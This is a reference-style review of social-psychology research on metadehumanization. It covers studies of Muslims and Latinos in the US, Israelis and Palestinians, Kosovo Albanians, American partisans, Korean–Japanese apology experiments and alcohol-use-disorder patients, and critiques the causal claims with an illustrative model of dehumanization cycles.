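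In *Backlash*, Kteily and Bruneau (2017) studied the dehumanization of Mexican immigrants and Muslims during the 2016 US Republican presidential primaries. Several candidates, especially Donald Trump, campaigned on harsh measures against these groups. In two studies, they found that Americans blatantly dehumanized both groups, and that those who did so more were more likely to support the aggressive policies the candidates proposed. Dehumanization was also strongly associated with support for the Republican candidates, particularly Trump.

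Two further studies surveyed Latinos and Muslims living in the United States. Both groups felt heavily dehumanized. The more dehumanized respondents felt, the more they tended to favor violent over non-violent collective action (protest and other joint efforts on behalf of their group), and the less willing they were to help with counter-terrorism. Together these results suggest that weaker groups, like stronger ones, respond with hostility when they believe another group dehumanizes them.

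An association like this can be statistically significant even when nearly everyone rejects violence, if the people who feel most dehumanized reject it a little less firmly. It therefore does not mean that many Latinos or Muslims favoured violence.

Unwillingness to help the authorities can also come from fear or distrust, although Kteily and Bruneau count it as a hostile response, and in some cases it may be one. A Muslim who believes that police officers see Muslims as animals can expect them to treat her or her neighbour badly. That gives her a reason to keep quiet even if she bears the police no ill will and thinks of them as fully human. To separate caution from retaliation, a survey would need to ask people what they expect to happen if they report something, and whether they would help if they could do so safely.

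The comparison with powerful groups shows that equally strong attitudes might produce very different amounts of harm, depending on what each group is able to do. An American who comes to see Arabs as less than human can vote for a candidate who promises drone strikes or a ban on immigration, and the state will carry out the policy. A Muslim American has no comparable way to act on her attitudes. She can protest, refuse to cooperate or withdraw, and protesting may expose her to arrest.

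It is hard to tell whether dominant and disadvantaged groups respond equally strongly when they believe they are dehumanized, because researchers asked them about different actions. Support for torturing terrorists can't be compared directly with support for violent protest. Surveys that ask both sides of a conflict the same questions avoid this problem. When Bruneau and Kteily did this during the 2014 Gaza war, they found that Israelis and Palestinians dehumanized each other to a similar, extreme degree. Weakness evidently does not prevent people from dehumanizing those who dominate them. It may still affect how they act on the attitude, since a minority that depends on the majority for jobs and safety risks more by showing contempt, and some of its members hope to be accepted rather than to get even.

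The two kinds of group also differ in how accurate the belief is. The first two *Backlash* studies confirmed that many Americans did dehumanize Mexican immigrants and Muslims, so the Latinos and Muslims who felt dehumanized were right. Landry and colleagues corrected the exaggerated beliefs of American Democrats and Republicans, but similar corrections would have helped these Latinos and Muslims much less.

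Kteily and Bruneau warn that dehumanizing a minority may be self-fulfilling. If officials treat Muslims as a threat, and Muslims then stop reporting suspicious behaviour, the officials may take the silence as proof that they were right. John Kerry, then the American secretary of state, raised a related fear when he said that Trump's statements gave ISIS a recruitment tool. The *Backlash* results offer some support for Kteily and Bruneau's worry but less for Kerry's, because withholding help from the police is very different from joining a terrorist group. The studies also surveyed each side separately and only once, so they cannot show whether the majority reacts to the minority's response.

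### Why a single survey cannot show what comes first

Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau presented these surveys as evidence that metadehumanization leads to dehumanization and then to aggression. But a survey that questions people once gives the same results under several different orders of events. Suppose that metadehumanization correlates at .4 with dehumanization, and that dehumanization correlates at .5 with hostility. Here are three accounts of how that might come about:

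> feeling dehumanized → dehumanizing them → hostility
>
> hostility → dehumanizing them → feeling dehumanized
>
> feeling dehumanized ← dehumanizing them → hostility

All three accounts predict a correlation of .2 between feeling dehumanized and hostility. The top account, which is the theory, gives .4 × .5. In the middle account, people who want a war come to see the enemy as animals to justify it, then assume that the enemy sees them the same way, which gives .5 × .4. In the bottom account, people who already see a group as animals become hostile to it and separately come to expect its contempt, which again gives .2. The other two correlations are also the same in every account, so no analysis of the three correlations can show which account is true.

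Researchers therefore need other grounds for deciding the causal order. The 2016 experiment made Americans dehumanize a group more without making them feel more dehumanized by it. Within the limits already described, this counts somewhat against the idea that dehumanizing a group makes people feel dehumanized by it. The order of the questions in Landry and colleagues' survey does not help, because respondents stated their own hostility before saying how Russians and Arabs saw Americans. Someone who has just endorsed military action against Russia may find it comfortable to add that Russians see her as subhuman.

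A shared cause is the more serious rival, and the figures for Russia show how well it could imitate the theory. Imagine that neither belief affects the other. Instead, a general suspicion of Russia, stirred up by the election controversy, correlates at .60 with feeling dehumanized, .60 with dehumanizing Russians and .65 with hostility. Multiplying gives the correlations that this would produce:

> feeling dehumanized and dehumanizing: .60 × .60 = .36
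>
> feeling dehumanized and hostility: .60 × .65 = .39

Landry and colleagues reported exactly these two correlations. A mediation analysis of the imaginary data would find a direct effect of 0.29 standard deviations and an indirect effect of 0.10 through dehumanization. With 366 respondents, the indirect effect would be clearly significant, even though feeling dehumanized causes nothing in this example.

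Researchers usually adjust for other attitudes to reduce confounding. This helped to some extent in the real survey, where adjustment shrank the effects to 0.18 and 0.03. The remaining effects could be real or could reflect background attitudes that the questions missed. Landry and colleagues measured conservatism with a single slider, which captures a person's politics only roughly, so adjusting for it leaves some of the influence of politics in the results. Their two metaprejudice questions agreed closely (a correlation of .82 for Russians), so less of that belief's influence is likely to remain.

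In the most serious conflicts, violence could plausibly cause both dehumanization and metadehumanization. Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) found that blatant but not subtle dehumanization rose sharply just after the Boston Marathon bombings in the United States and after the Woolwich attack in England, in which two Islamist extremists killed a British soldier. After such an attack, people may conclude both that the attackers' group is less than human and that the group sees them that way, without either belief causing the other. War memories could work similarly, and *Ameliorating War's Shadows*, which reports a survey in Kosovo, placed such memories before metadehumanization in its model.

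The Paris attack could have produced the correlations in the ISIS survey only if it affected respondents unequally, since all of them were Americans who had lived through the same week of news. Some may have watched hours of coverage while others barely noticed, or some may have already feared Islamist terrorism. These differences are plausible, and a survey could measure the first by asking how closely people had followed the news.

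Accurate perceptions can also make it harder to interpret the correlation between feeling dehumanized and dehumanizing others. An Israeli who feels dehumanized by Palestinians may have heard them say dehumanizing things, perhaps while he was a soldier at a checkpoint and his own conduct gave them reason to. His contempt would then have come before their response, and he would have correctly concluded from that response that they dehumanized him. This belief might increase his contempt, as the theory holds, but the correlation would partly reflect his own earlier behaviour. Comparing respondents who have met Palestinians with those who never have would help to separate the two effects, since this account would not fit the second group.

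A panel study, which questions the same people several times, can help show which comes first, feeling dehumanized or dehumanizing others. Researchers could compare Israelis who rated Palestinians' humanity equally in March but differed in how dehumanized they felt by Palestinians, and see whether the ratings of those who felt more dehumanized had fallen further by September. They could also test the reverse, whether Israelis who dehumanized Palestinians more in March came to feel more dehumanized later. If only the first comparison found a difference, it would be hard to claim that dehumanizing others comes first.

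This approach is hard in practice because Kteily and colleagues also found that measures of blatant dehumanization are reliable over time. If people give much the same ratings in September as in March, an earlier belief has little change to predict, and the study needs a very large sample or an event that shifts opinion between the two rounds. An attack would shift opinion, but it would also bring back the problem of a shared cause, since it could change both beliefs at once. Frequent short surveys about both beliefs, before and after the event, would at least show whether people start to feel dehumanized before they begin to dehumanize.

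## Whether the response becomes a cycle, and what reverses it

*They see us as less than human* (2016) presents metadehumanization as a contributor to "cycles of ongoing violence and animosity". This goes further than the finding that people who feel dehumanized dehumanize in return. For a cycle, one group's reaction has to reach the other group and provoke a reaction there. With two groups, A and B, the links are these:

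> A dehumanizes B → B notices → B dehumanizes A → B's words or acts show it → A notices → A dehumanizes B more

Researchers have mostly tested whether a group that notices another's contempt dehumanizes that group in return, and the results are mixed. Other studies help show whether groups notice contempt by comparing how much one group thinks the other feels with how much the other reports. These comparisons show whether the belief is accurate on average at one moment, but not whether it rises when the contempt does.

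American Muslims' reluctance to help with counter-terrorism and the petition about Iran offer some evidence that people act on their dehumanization of another group. Police officers or Iranians could notice such acts, but the researchers did not ask whether they did. None of the studies described here follows a reaction from one group to the other and back.

A cycle could also arise within one group, without any response from the other, if dehumanizing the other group made members feel more dehumanized by it. Study 1c in the 2016 paper found no sign of this, so a cycle probably needs two groups that respond to each other.

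### Both sides of the 2014 Gaza war

If each side's contempt raises the other's, the two should tend to become more alike. Bruneau and Kteily compared Israelis and Palestinians in August 2014. Early that month, during the war in Gaza, they surveyed 521 Israelis through an online panel. About two weeks later, as the war was ending, they surveyed 354 Palestinians in the West Bank, whom an employment agency had invited by text message. Both groups rated themselves and each other on the Ascent scale.

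| | Israelis rating Palestinians | Palestinians rating Israelis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating of the other side (0 to 100) | 41.21 | 45.03 |
| Average gap below their own group | 39.81 | 37.03 |
| Gap that half the sample exceeded | 40 | about 35 |
| Gap that a quarter of the sample exceeded | 69 | nearly 88 |

Israelis and Palestinians each placed the other group closer to the four-legged ancestor than to the modern human. The two average gaps did not differ significantly. After adjustment for age, education, politics and perceived power, Israelis dehumanized the other group slightly more (p = .02). Palestinians' answers were more spread out, and at least a quarter of them came close to the largest possible gap.

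Israelis and Palestinians who dehumanized the other group more were also less willing to negotiate. Such Israelis were more supportive of collective aggression, and such Palestinians were less trusting. Palestinians expressed more willingness to negotiate than Israelis did, although they felt more hostile and less hopeful.

A cycle would fit these results, but so would several other explanations. Bruneau and Kteily say the reasons for the symmetry are unclear, but suggest that perceived brutality may matter most. Palestinians could accept that Israel was richer and more technically advanced and still see its conduct in the war as savage. Israelis could reach the same judgement about Palestinians because of rocket fire and earlier attacks. Each side would then be responding to what the other did, regardless of how it thought the other saw it.

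The reported measures do not include how dehumanized respondents felt, so the results can't distinguish this explanation from the 2016 model. In both samples, people who thought their own side had more power dehumanized the other side more (the correlation was .14 among Israelis and .27 among Palestinians). This is slightly at odds with the model, because if dehumanization were mainly a reply to humiliation, one might expect it to be strongest among those who felt weakest. The correlations are weak, though, and people who feel powerful may also be quicker to take offence.

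The averages may also match partly because of who took part. Neither group was a random sample of its population, the Israelis were about 12 years older on average, and the Palestinians lived in the West Bank while the fighting was in Gaza.

### How well people judge the other side's contempt

The cycle also depends on how each side thinks the other sees it. Moore-Berg and colleagues (2020) asked a nationally representative sample of American Democrats and Republicans how they saw the other party and how they thought it saw them. Landry and colleagues, who based their correction experiments on this survey, report that partisans thought the other party dehumanized them 186 percent more than it actually did. If, for example, Republicans' dehumanization of Democrats averaged 10 points out of 100, Democrats would have estimated it at nearly 29. Landry and colleagues also report that partisans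 in other samples overestimated it by a factor of two to three.

*Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites research showing that American partisans also overestimate the other side's willingness to use violence for political goals. In one survey, people guessed that 38 percent of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year, when the real figure was 2.2 percent. Exaggerated metadehumanization may therefore be part of a general habit of imagining opponents as extreme.

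Researchers know less about how these beliefs arise. *Why partisans feel hated*, which studies perceived animosity rather than perceived dehumanization, distinguishes differences between people from changes within one person. For instance, whether people who post about politics online feel more hated than those who don't is a separate question from whether a person feels more hated in weeks when she posts more than usual. The two relationships can have opposite signs. A cycle involves change over time, but nearly all the survey evidence on metadehumanization compares different people.

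Whether exaggeration speeds up a cycle depends on whether people multiply the true figure or add a fixed amount to it. Suppose again that Democrats guess 29 when the truth is 10. If they multiply the true figure by almost three, a rise from 10 to 15 will look to them like a rise from 29 to 43, and exaggeration will speed the cycle up. If they add 19 points, the same rise will look like 29 to 34. Exaggeration then keeps both sides more hostile than they would otherwise be, but it doesn't make either more sensitive to changes in the other.

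Democrats may also guess 29 regardless of what Republicans think, because they get the number from television or friends. In that case there is no cycle, since Democrats would not notice a rise in Republican contempt. But they would not notice a fall either, so their hostility could last for years after the reason for it had gone. Researchers cannot distinguish these three cases by comparing averages from a single survey.

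### What a runaway cycle would need

A small model, made for this reference and not taken from any of the studies, illustrates how strong the responses would have to be to become a cycle.

Suppose a speech raises group A's dehumanization of group B by 10 points on a 100-point scale. How much further A's dehumanization rises after B reacts depends on four rates, two for each group. A group's noticing rate is how many points its metadehumanization rises for each point that the other group's actual dehumanization of it rises. This rate depends on both how much contempt the other group shows and how much of it the group perceives. A group's responding rate is how many points its own dehumanization of the other group rises for each point of metadehumanization.

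> return to A = 10 × (B notices) × (B responds) × (A notices) × (A responds)

A disturbance grows only if the product of the four rates exceeds 1. If the product is 1.2, the 10 points return as 12, then 14.4, then 17.3, and keep growing until they reach the end of the scale. If it is 0.5, they return as 5, then 2.5, and die out.

The Russia experiment gives a rough value for responding. The "Animals" article raised metadehumanization by 36 percent of the length of its scale and dehumanization of Russians by 5 points out of 100. Dividing 5 by 36 gives a rate of about 0.14. If both sides responded like this and perceived each other accurately, the product would be

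> 1 × 0.14 × 1 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02

so about 2 percent of the disturbance would be left after one round, and the 10 points would return as 0.2.

The 5-point effect was barely significant, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 0 to about 10 points. At 10 points, the rate would be 0.28 and the return 8 percent. The estimated rate may be too high, because the article also convinced readers that Russians hated them, which may account for some of the 5 points. The table shows what different assumptions imply if both sides are alike.

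| Assumption | Noticing | Responding | Return from 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate perception, rate from the Russia experiment | 1 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Perception multiplied by 2.86, as partisans' errors might imply | 2.86 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| Accurate perception, break-even | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Perception multiplied by 2.86, break-even | 2.86 | 0.35 | 10 |

Even if partisans overestimate the other side's dehumanization by a factor of 2.86, a change in one side's dehumanization shrinks to about a sixth of its size with each round of responses. If they instead overestimate it by a constant 18.6 points, the change shrinks to 2 percent of its size each round, but each side ends up about 3 points more dehumanizing than it would be with accurate beliefs.

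Repeated exposure could change this more, since people in a conflict may meet signs of contempt every day. Suppose that each day's signs push dehumanization up by 0.14 for each point of metadehumanization, and that a share s of the accumulated effect survives to the next day. The long-run response is then

> 0.14 / (1 − s)

If half of each provocation's effect survives until the next one, the rate doubles to 0.28. If the groups perceive each other accurately, the rate reaches the break-even value of 1 when 86 percent survives. If their perceptions are exaggerated by a factor of 2.86, 60 percent is enough. Effects may not add up like this, because people get used to insults, and a second report that Russians despise Americans adds less than the first. But the 2 percent figure describes a single provocation, so it doesn't rule out a cycle between people who provoke each other constantly.

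Survivors of real attacks may come to see the attackers as savages because of the killing alone, a route that the four rates leave out. If contempt makes each side readier to attack, and attacks produce contempt, a cycle can run even if nobody thinks about how the other side sees them. This would be close to Bruneau and Kteily's explanation of the symmetry in Gaza. It would also mean that changing people's beliefs about the other side's opinion while the shelling continued would remove only part of the cause.

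The model also shows why similar levels of dehumanization on both sides are weak evidence of a cycle. Suppose that, if neither side reacted to the other, Israelis would rate Palestinians 50 points below themselves and Palestinians would rate Israelis 30 points below. If each side accurately perceives the other's ratings and the response rate is 0.14, the gaps settle at about 55 and 38. Both gaps grow, but the difference between them shrinks only from 20 points to 17.5. Halving that difference would require response rates at the break-even value. So at the response rate seen in the Russia experiment, two groups with similar levels must have been similar before they reacted to each other, perhaps because they were in the same war.

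If the two groups' responses to each other are weak enough for contempt to fade, goodwill will fade too. When only 2 percent of a change in A's dehumanization of B returns to A through B's response, a friendly gesture that lowers A's dehumanization by 10 points lowers it by only 0.2 more once B has responded. One gesture can start a "virtuous cycle" only if the groups respond to each other strongly enough to also produce a spiral of contempt.

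### Learning that the other side sees one as human

The obvious way to try to reverse the cycle is metahumanization, which means leading people to believe that the other group sees them as human. In Study 6 of the 2016 paper, Americans read an article suggesting that Muslims in the Middle East recognized Americans' humanity. According to Landry and colleagues' summary, the readers then felt less dehumanized and dehumanized Muslims less.

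Pavetich and Stathi had less consistent results with the same idea. The humanizing text raised the rating by nearly 19 points in their first Canadian study, but by only 9.66 points in Britain and 5.42 in a second Canadian study, and neither of the smaller gains was significant. In that second Canadian study, the text worked much better for people who had said beforehand that they found Muslims very threatening, raising the rating by about 21 points (95 percent interval, 8 to 35).

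This could mean that reassurance helps most where people are most afraid. Or people who felt no threat may have dehumanized the other group too little for their scores to fall much, which is how Landry and colleagues explain the weak results overall. Control participants in their own partisan studies scored 97 percent higher on dehumanization than those in Pavetich and Stathi's. Most of these readers had not lived through violence by the group they were reading about.

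### Three studies in Kosovo

In *Ameliorating War's Shadows*, Borinca, Stathi and Gkinopoulos (2025) studied Kosovo Albanians who had lived through the Kosovo war or had relatives who did. Serbian forces drove out or killed Kosovo Albanians in an ethnic cleansing campaign in 1998 and 1999, and about 10,000 died. Serbia has neither apologized nor recognized Kosovo's independence, and in a recent poll 83 percent of Kosovars called Serbia a threat.

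The first study surveyed 200 people in the city of Prizren. They rated how often they had disturbing memories and dreams of the war and how much they avoided reminders of it. They also answered the metadehumanization items about Serbs, and rated how well words such as "savage" and "primitive" described Serbs. On 7-point scales, they averaged 5.61 for feeling dehumanized by Serbs, 5.38 for dehumanizing Serbs, and 1.96 for feeling at peace with them.

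People with more disturbing war memories felt more dehumanized, and those who felt more dehumanized also dehumanized Serbs more. After adjustment for war memories and past contact with Serbs, each extra point of metadehumanization went with 0.17 points more dehumanization. This estimate comes from a single survey, but it is close to the 0.14 from the Russia experiment. The indirect effect of memories on willingness to have contact with Serbs, through metadehumanization and then dehumanization, was statistically significant but only −0.01 on a 7-point scale, too small to have much practical importance.

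For the second study, the researchers recruited 201 people in the region of Peja and randomly assigned them to three groups of 67. Two groups read about an invented survey in which Serbs rated themselves at 96 out of 100 for being evolved and civilized. In the humanizing version, Serbs also rated Kosovo Albanians at 96, and in the dehumanizing version they rated them at 67. The control group read nothing. All scores in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

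| | Humanizing message | Dehumanizing message | No message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling dehumanized by Serbs | 3.40 | 4.97 | 5.14 |
| Dehumanizing Serbs | 3.13 | 5.16 | 5.14 |
| Willingness to have contact | 5.01 | 3.08 | 3.49 |
| Feeling at peace with Serbs | 4.87 | 2.48 | 3.04 |

The humanizing message had large effects on everything the researchers measured. The dehumanizing message left dehumanization at the control group's level, probably because people already believed it. Its readers felt slightly less dehumanized than people who had read nothing, so the rating of 67 may even have been better than some of them expected. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when people in a post-war society learn that the other side despises them more than they thought.

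The dehumanizing message reduced readers' willingness to have contact with Serbs (p = .003) and their feelings of peace (p = .021). It did not change how human they considered Serbs, so some other reaction must explain these effects, perhaps anger or a reluctance to meet people who look down on them. This fits poorly with the idea that feeling insulted leads to hostility mainly through dehumanizing the other group in return.

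The response rate was far higher for the humanizing message than in the Russia experiment. Compared with no message, it lowered metadehumanization by 1.74 points and dehumanization by 2.01, or about 1.2 points of dehumanization for each point of metadehumanization. The researchers' adjusted analysis puts the fall in dehumanization nearer 1.3 points, which lowers the rate to about 0.7. In the model, if both sides perceive each other's views accurately, a rate of 1.2 would make goodwill grow, while a rate of 0.7 would return about half of it in each round.

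These figures probably overstate the response. Participants read on a paper questionnaire that Serbs had rated Albanians generously and were then asked to rate Serbs, so they could easily guess the polite answer. The calculation also assumes that the message worked only by changing how dehumanized people felt, but it may also have led them to think that Serbs liked them or wanted peace. Still, the contrast with the Russia experiment suggests that people may respond more strongly to respect from a former enemy, when they expect contempt, than to contempt from a distant country.

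The humanizing message had less effect on people with more disturbing war memories. For people one standard deviation below the average memory score, the researchers estimated that it reduced dehumanization from 5.58 to 3.12. For people one standard deviation above the average, the estimated reduction was from 5.57 to 4.55, less than half as much. People with the worst memories are also the ones a peace programme would most need to reach.

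### What the third Kosovo study cannot show

The third study, with 201 people in Gjakova and Klina, repeated the two messages and added a measure of competitive victimhood, the conviction that one's own group has suffered more than the other. One item was "Kosovars have experienced more terrible atrocities than Serbs". The researchers left out the control group because it had looked like the dehumanizing group in the study before. These are the estimates for people with few and with many disturbing memories:

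| | Few: humanizing | Few: dehumanizing | Many: humanizing | Many: dehumanizing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling dehumanized by Serbs | 2.86 | 4.82 | 5.66 | 5.60 |
| Dehumanizing Serbs | 2.57 | 4.42 | 5.06 | 5.60 |
| Willingness to have contact | 5.14 | 3.81 | 3.49 | 2.96 |
| Competitive victimhood | 3.08 | 5.54 | 6.58 | 6.41 |

Without a control group, it is impossible to tell which message produced the differences. Among people with few memories, competitive victimhood was 2.46 points lower after the humanizing message than after the dehumanizing one. The paper describes this as a reduction through metahumanization, but the dehumanizing message may have raised competitive victimhood, since people told that the perpetrators look down on them could well insist on how much they suffered. The second study can't settle this because it did not measure competitive victimhood. On contact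 and feelings of peace, its control group was significantly better disposed toward Serbs than the group that read the dehumanizing message, so the two groups were not interchangeable on those measures either.

The two groups may also not have been alike to begin with. The raw difference in dehumanization between them is 2.26 points, but it falls to about 1.2 after adjustment for war memories and past contact. If random assignment had balanced the groups, adjusting for something measured beforehand should change little, so a drop by nearly half suggests that people who read the humanizing message had considerably fewer disturbing memories. With about 100 people in each group, chance would rarely produce an imbalance that large. The main text gives only the average memory score for both groups combined, so readers can't check this there. The adjusted figures are safer to use.

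For people with many disturbing memories, the humanizing message did not change how dehumanized they felt. They may not have believed it. In the model, their rate of noticing is close to zero, so good news about Serbian opinion would have no effect and they would keep responding to what they remember. Yet their dehumanization of Serbs was about half a point lower after the humanizing message (p = .010). If they didn't believe that Serbs saw them as human, something else must explain this, such as a wish to give a suitable answer or a remaining difference between the groups.

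### Gestures from the other side

A government or a public can also signal respect through its actions. *Apology and Its Acceptance* tested this on both sides of the dispute over the Japanese military's sexual slavery of Korean women in the Second World War. In the first experiment, 120 Korean students read that Japan had apologized, read that it had refused to, or read about its climate. They then rated Japanese people on human nature, the warmth and feeling that distinguish people from machines in Haslam's model.

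*Apology and Its Acceptance* reports that Korean students' ratings of the Japanese averaged 4.46 out of 7 after the apology, 3.82 after the refusal and 4.61 after the article on climate. The apology therefore barely changed the students' view of the Japanese, and the refusal worsened it. The pattern was the reverse in Kosovo, where it was the friendly message that had an effect. The two groups may have responded differently because they had different expectations. The climate article also let the Korean students rate the Japanese without thinking about the war, whereas the Kosovo questionnaire had just asked people about their memories of it. An apology that the students had reason to doubt may also have reminded them of the crime.

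In a second experiment, 209 Japanese students credited Koreans with more of the qualities that distinguish people from animals after reading that Koreans had accepted Japan's apology than after reading that they had rejected it. Together, the experiments show members of each group responding to a reported gesture from the other. This is closer to evidence of a cycle than a study of one group would be, but the gestures were invented, and neither group learned how the other had really reacted.

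### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Where people overestimate the other side's contempt, researchers can tell them the truth, which, unlike an invented humanizing message, can be used outside an experiment. Landry and colleagues did this with American partisans in three experiments, using the findings of Moore-Berg and colleagues.

In the first experiment, with 1,107 partisans, the correction reduced dehumanization of the other party by 0.40 standard deviations after adjustment for dislike. But the researchers had removed people who failed questions about the message, and only those who received it could fail, so the remaining correction group may have been more attentive than the control group. In the experiment that also tested a correction about dislike, they addressed this by questioning control participants in the same way after the measurements.

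The third experiment tested how long the effect lasts. The sample resembled the two parties in age, gender and race. Participants read either the correction or nothing, and 2,127 of them answered the same questions again about six days later. The table gives the reductions, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Right after the correction | About six days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dehumanization of the other party | 0.56 | 0.32 |
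| Dislike of the other party | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Wish to keep members of the other party at a distance | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Willingness to harm the other party at democracy's expense | 0.10 | 0.06, not significant |

A little over half of the effect on dehumanization remained after six days. That is better than some earlier attempts, including a similar correction by other researchers, mentioned by Landry and colleagues, whose effect had disappeared after a week. The effects on the outcomes closest to hostile behaviour were small from the start. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites research in which correcting mistaken beliefs also reduced support for partisan violence, but the six-day results are a reason to ask how long such reductions last.

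Two measurements can't show what happens to the effect after the second one. If it kept shrinking at the same pace, it would halve about every eight days and be close to nothing after a month. But the effect was no stronger among people who answered the follow-up sooner than among those who answered later, which suggests that it may have dropped quickly and then levelled off. A third measurement after several months would help show whether the effect fades or persists.

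The correction's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.32 in six and a half days, so about 92 percent of it remained from one day to the next. In the model, daily provocations would need only 86 percent of their effect to remain each day to produce a runaway cycle between sides that perceive each other accurately. Nobody has shown that an insult fades as slowly as a correction does, or that repeated insults add up in full. If both were true, years of hostile news could have a dangerous effect even though one article has a small one.

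The correction worked better for Democrats than for Republicans. Among Republicans, it reduced dehumanization by less, the reductions in dislike and social distance had disappeared by the follow-up, and it had no effect on willingness to harm the other party. A campaign that changed mainly one party's beliefs could still lower hostility overall, but in the model the return depends on all four rates, so a weak response on one side limits how far any improvement can spread.

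Landry and colleagues suggest spreading the correction through radio and television. They also think its effects might build on themselves, because partisans who keep less distance from the other party may meet more of its members, and contact tends to reduce dehumanization. A long campaign with regular surveys of both parties would show whether repeated messages have a larger effect, and whether Republicans begin to feel less dehumanized once Democrats actually think better of them.

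## What being treated as an object does to individuals

Most research so far has examined people who believe that others see their nation, religion or political party as less than human. People can also believe that others see them personally this way, for example when doctors discuss a patient at her bedside as if she were not there. Psychologists who study such cases report sadness, shame, low self-esteem and withdrawal more often than retaliation, but they have also asked about retaliation less often.

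### Exclusion and everyday mistreatment

The psychologists Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian ran two experiments for *Excluded from humanity* (2010). In one, participants wrote about a time someone excluded them, a time someone included them, or an everyday experience, then rated themselves and the other person on traits that people regard as human. In the other, participants played Cyberball, a computer game of catch, believing they were online with two strangers, who either threw them the ball or did not.

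In both experiments, excluded people rated both themselves and those who had excluded them as less human. The excluded Cyberball players also believed that the strangers saw them as less human. Exclusion mainly affected ratings of warmth and feeling, the qualities that mechanistic dehumanization denies.

A few minutes of a ball game were enough to produce a personal version of reciprocal dehumanization. But the 2016 model does not predict that the players would also think less of themselves, because in it people think less of the other side to restore their own standing. The players' view of the strangers may also have been partly fair, since people who never throw you the ball are behaving coldly.

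Bastian and Haslam later asked people to imagine different kinds of mistreatment, such as betrayal, humiliation or being used as a means to an end. Treatment that denied a person equal status was associated with painful self-consciousness, shame and guilt. Treatment that ignored their existence as a person was associated with sadness, anger and cognitive deconstruction, a numb, apathetic state in which people focus on the present and avoid meaningful thought. Participants felt most strongly that their identity was disregarded when the mistreatment denied them warmth and feeling. Because they only imagined the situations, their answers show what people expect to feel.

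Someone treated as an object could become angry enough to retaliate or too numb to do so. Kipling Williams, the psychologist who created Cyberball, describes aggression as one way people regain control after being excluded. PsyPost quotes his warning that "there can be negative consequences" when excluded people form a group.

Hurting someone also affects the person who does it. Bastian, Jetten and colleagues (2012), in *Losing Our Humanity*, found that people who ostracized others saw themselves as less human afterwards. Bastian and Crimston, in *Self-dehumanization*, suggest that this may motivate them to make amends, perhaps to regain the humanity they feel they have lost. The 2016 chain has no step in which a wish to make amends slows retaliation. That wish may be weak in people who are hitting back, since they can tell themselves the other person deserved it.

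### Patients with severe alcohol use disorder

For *Metadehumanization in severe alcohol-use disorders* (2020), Fontesse, Stinglhamber and colleagues surveyed 120 patients in six Belgian hospitals who had spent at least 14 days in detoxification treatment. The patients rated their agreement with 13 statements, such as "As an alcohol-dependent person, society treats me like an animal", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.20, so the typical patient mildly disagreed. If the scores follow a bell curve, about three in ten patients scored above the midpoint.

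Patients who felt more dehumanized also felt that society met fewer of their basic needs, such as belonging and control. This link was 0.41 in standard-deviation units after Fontesse and colleagues removed the part of the dehumanization score explained by patients' awareness of stereotypes about alcoholics. These patients also had lower self-esteem and were less likely to seek support from others when something troubled them (−0.20). After the same adjustment, they did not report more negative emotions overall.

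Fontesse, Demoulin and colleagues (2021) used data from 110 of the same patients to study self-dehumanization, or coming to see oneself as less than human (*Metadehumanization and Self-dehumanization are Linked to Reduced Drinking Refusal Self-Efficacy*). Patients rated statements such as "I sometimes consider myself as a sub-evolved being". The table shows, in standard-deviation units, how feeling dehumanized by society and self-dehumanization were each related to three outcomes.

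| Outcome | Feeling dehumanized, alone | Feeling dehumanized, adjusted for self-dehumanization | Self-dehumanization, adjusted for feeling dehumanized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Depression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Confidence in refusing a drink | −0.25 | −0.11 | −0.30 |

Feeling dehumanized by society was related to self-dehumanization at 0.45, and self-dehumanization was related to depression at 0.46. The product, 0.21, is the whole link between feeling dehumanized and depression, so in this analysis the two were related entirely through how patients saw themselves.

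The order could also be reversed, as Fontesse and colleagues acknowledge. A depressed patient may think badly of herself and assume that everyone else does too. The two dehumanization questionnaires also use almost the same 13 descriptions, which makes their scores more alike. One of these descriptions, "someone lacking emotions", could describe a symptom of depression. The researchers measured patients' confidence in refusing a drink but did not follow them to see who relapsed.

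People can know that others despise them without agreeing. *Self-dehumanisation in severe alcohol use disorder* (Fontesse, Stinglhamber and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients who were more aware of the stigma felt more dehumanized, while those who applied the stigma to themselves also dehumanized themselves more. This may help explain why some people turn against those who insult them while others turn against themselves, since patients have reason to be angry if they think society is wrong about them and ashamed if they think it is right. The clinical studies did not test this, because they did not ask patients how they saw the people who looked down on them.

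In *Suicidal ideations and self-dehumanization in recently detoxified patients*, Fontesse, Chevallereau and colleagues (2023) measured self-dehumanization indirectly, by how quickly 35 patients paired words about themselves with words about animals or objects. Patients who more readily linked themselves with animals were less interested in social activities (a correlation of −0.39), but not in solitary ones. Linking themselves with objects showed no such relation, and neither did feeling dehumanized by society. With 35 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant, and the researchers tested several measures against several outcomes, so one or two findings could be due to chance.

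Not all patients dehumanize themselves. In *Study of the Association of Insecure Attachment With the Dehumanization and Self-Dehumanization*, a survey of 200 people in hospital in Athens, neither patients with psychosis nor those with physical illness saw themselves as animals or machines.

Some people may even come to see themselves as machines to protect themselves from painful feelings. According to the review of earlier research in *Validation of Two Instruments for the Measurement of Dehumanization and Self-Dehumanization*, medical staff under constant stress may do this, and those who do also tend to treat patients as objects, so the harm spreads to people who did not cause it.

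### Telling people that others took them for a computer

Most methods of making people feel dehumanized also insult them in other ways. Zhang and colleagues (2017), for example, gave participants made-up feedback in which a partner described them as uncivilized or as cold and passive. Anyone might resent this without feeling less than human. In 2026, members of the Belgian group that studied the alcohol patients published the Metadehumanization Induction Task, which they designed to separate feeling dehumanized from feeling bad.

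In the task, participants first look at ten photographs of people's eyes, name the emotion in each and briefly justify their answer. Next, they read similar answers and judge whether a person or a computer wrote them. Two to four days later, they read judgements of their own answers, which the researchers have invented but present as coming from other participants. Each judgement places them on one scale from non-human to human and another from negative to positive.

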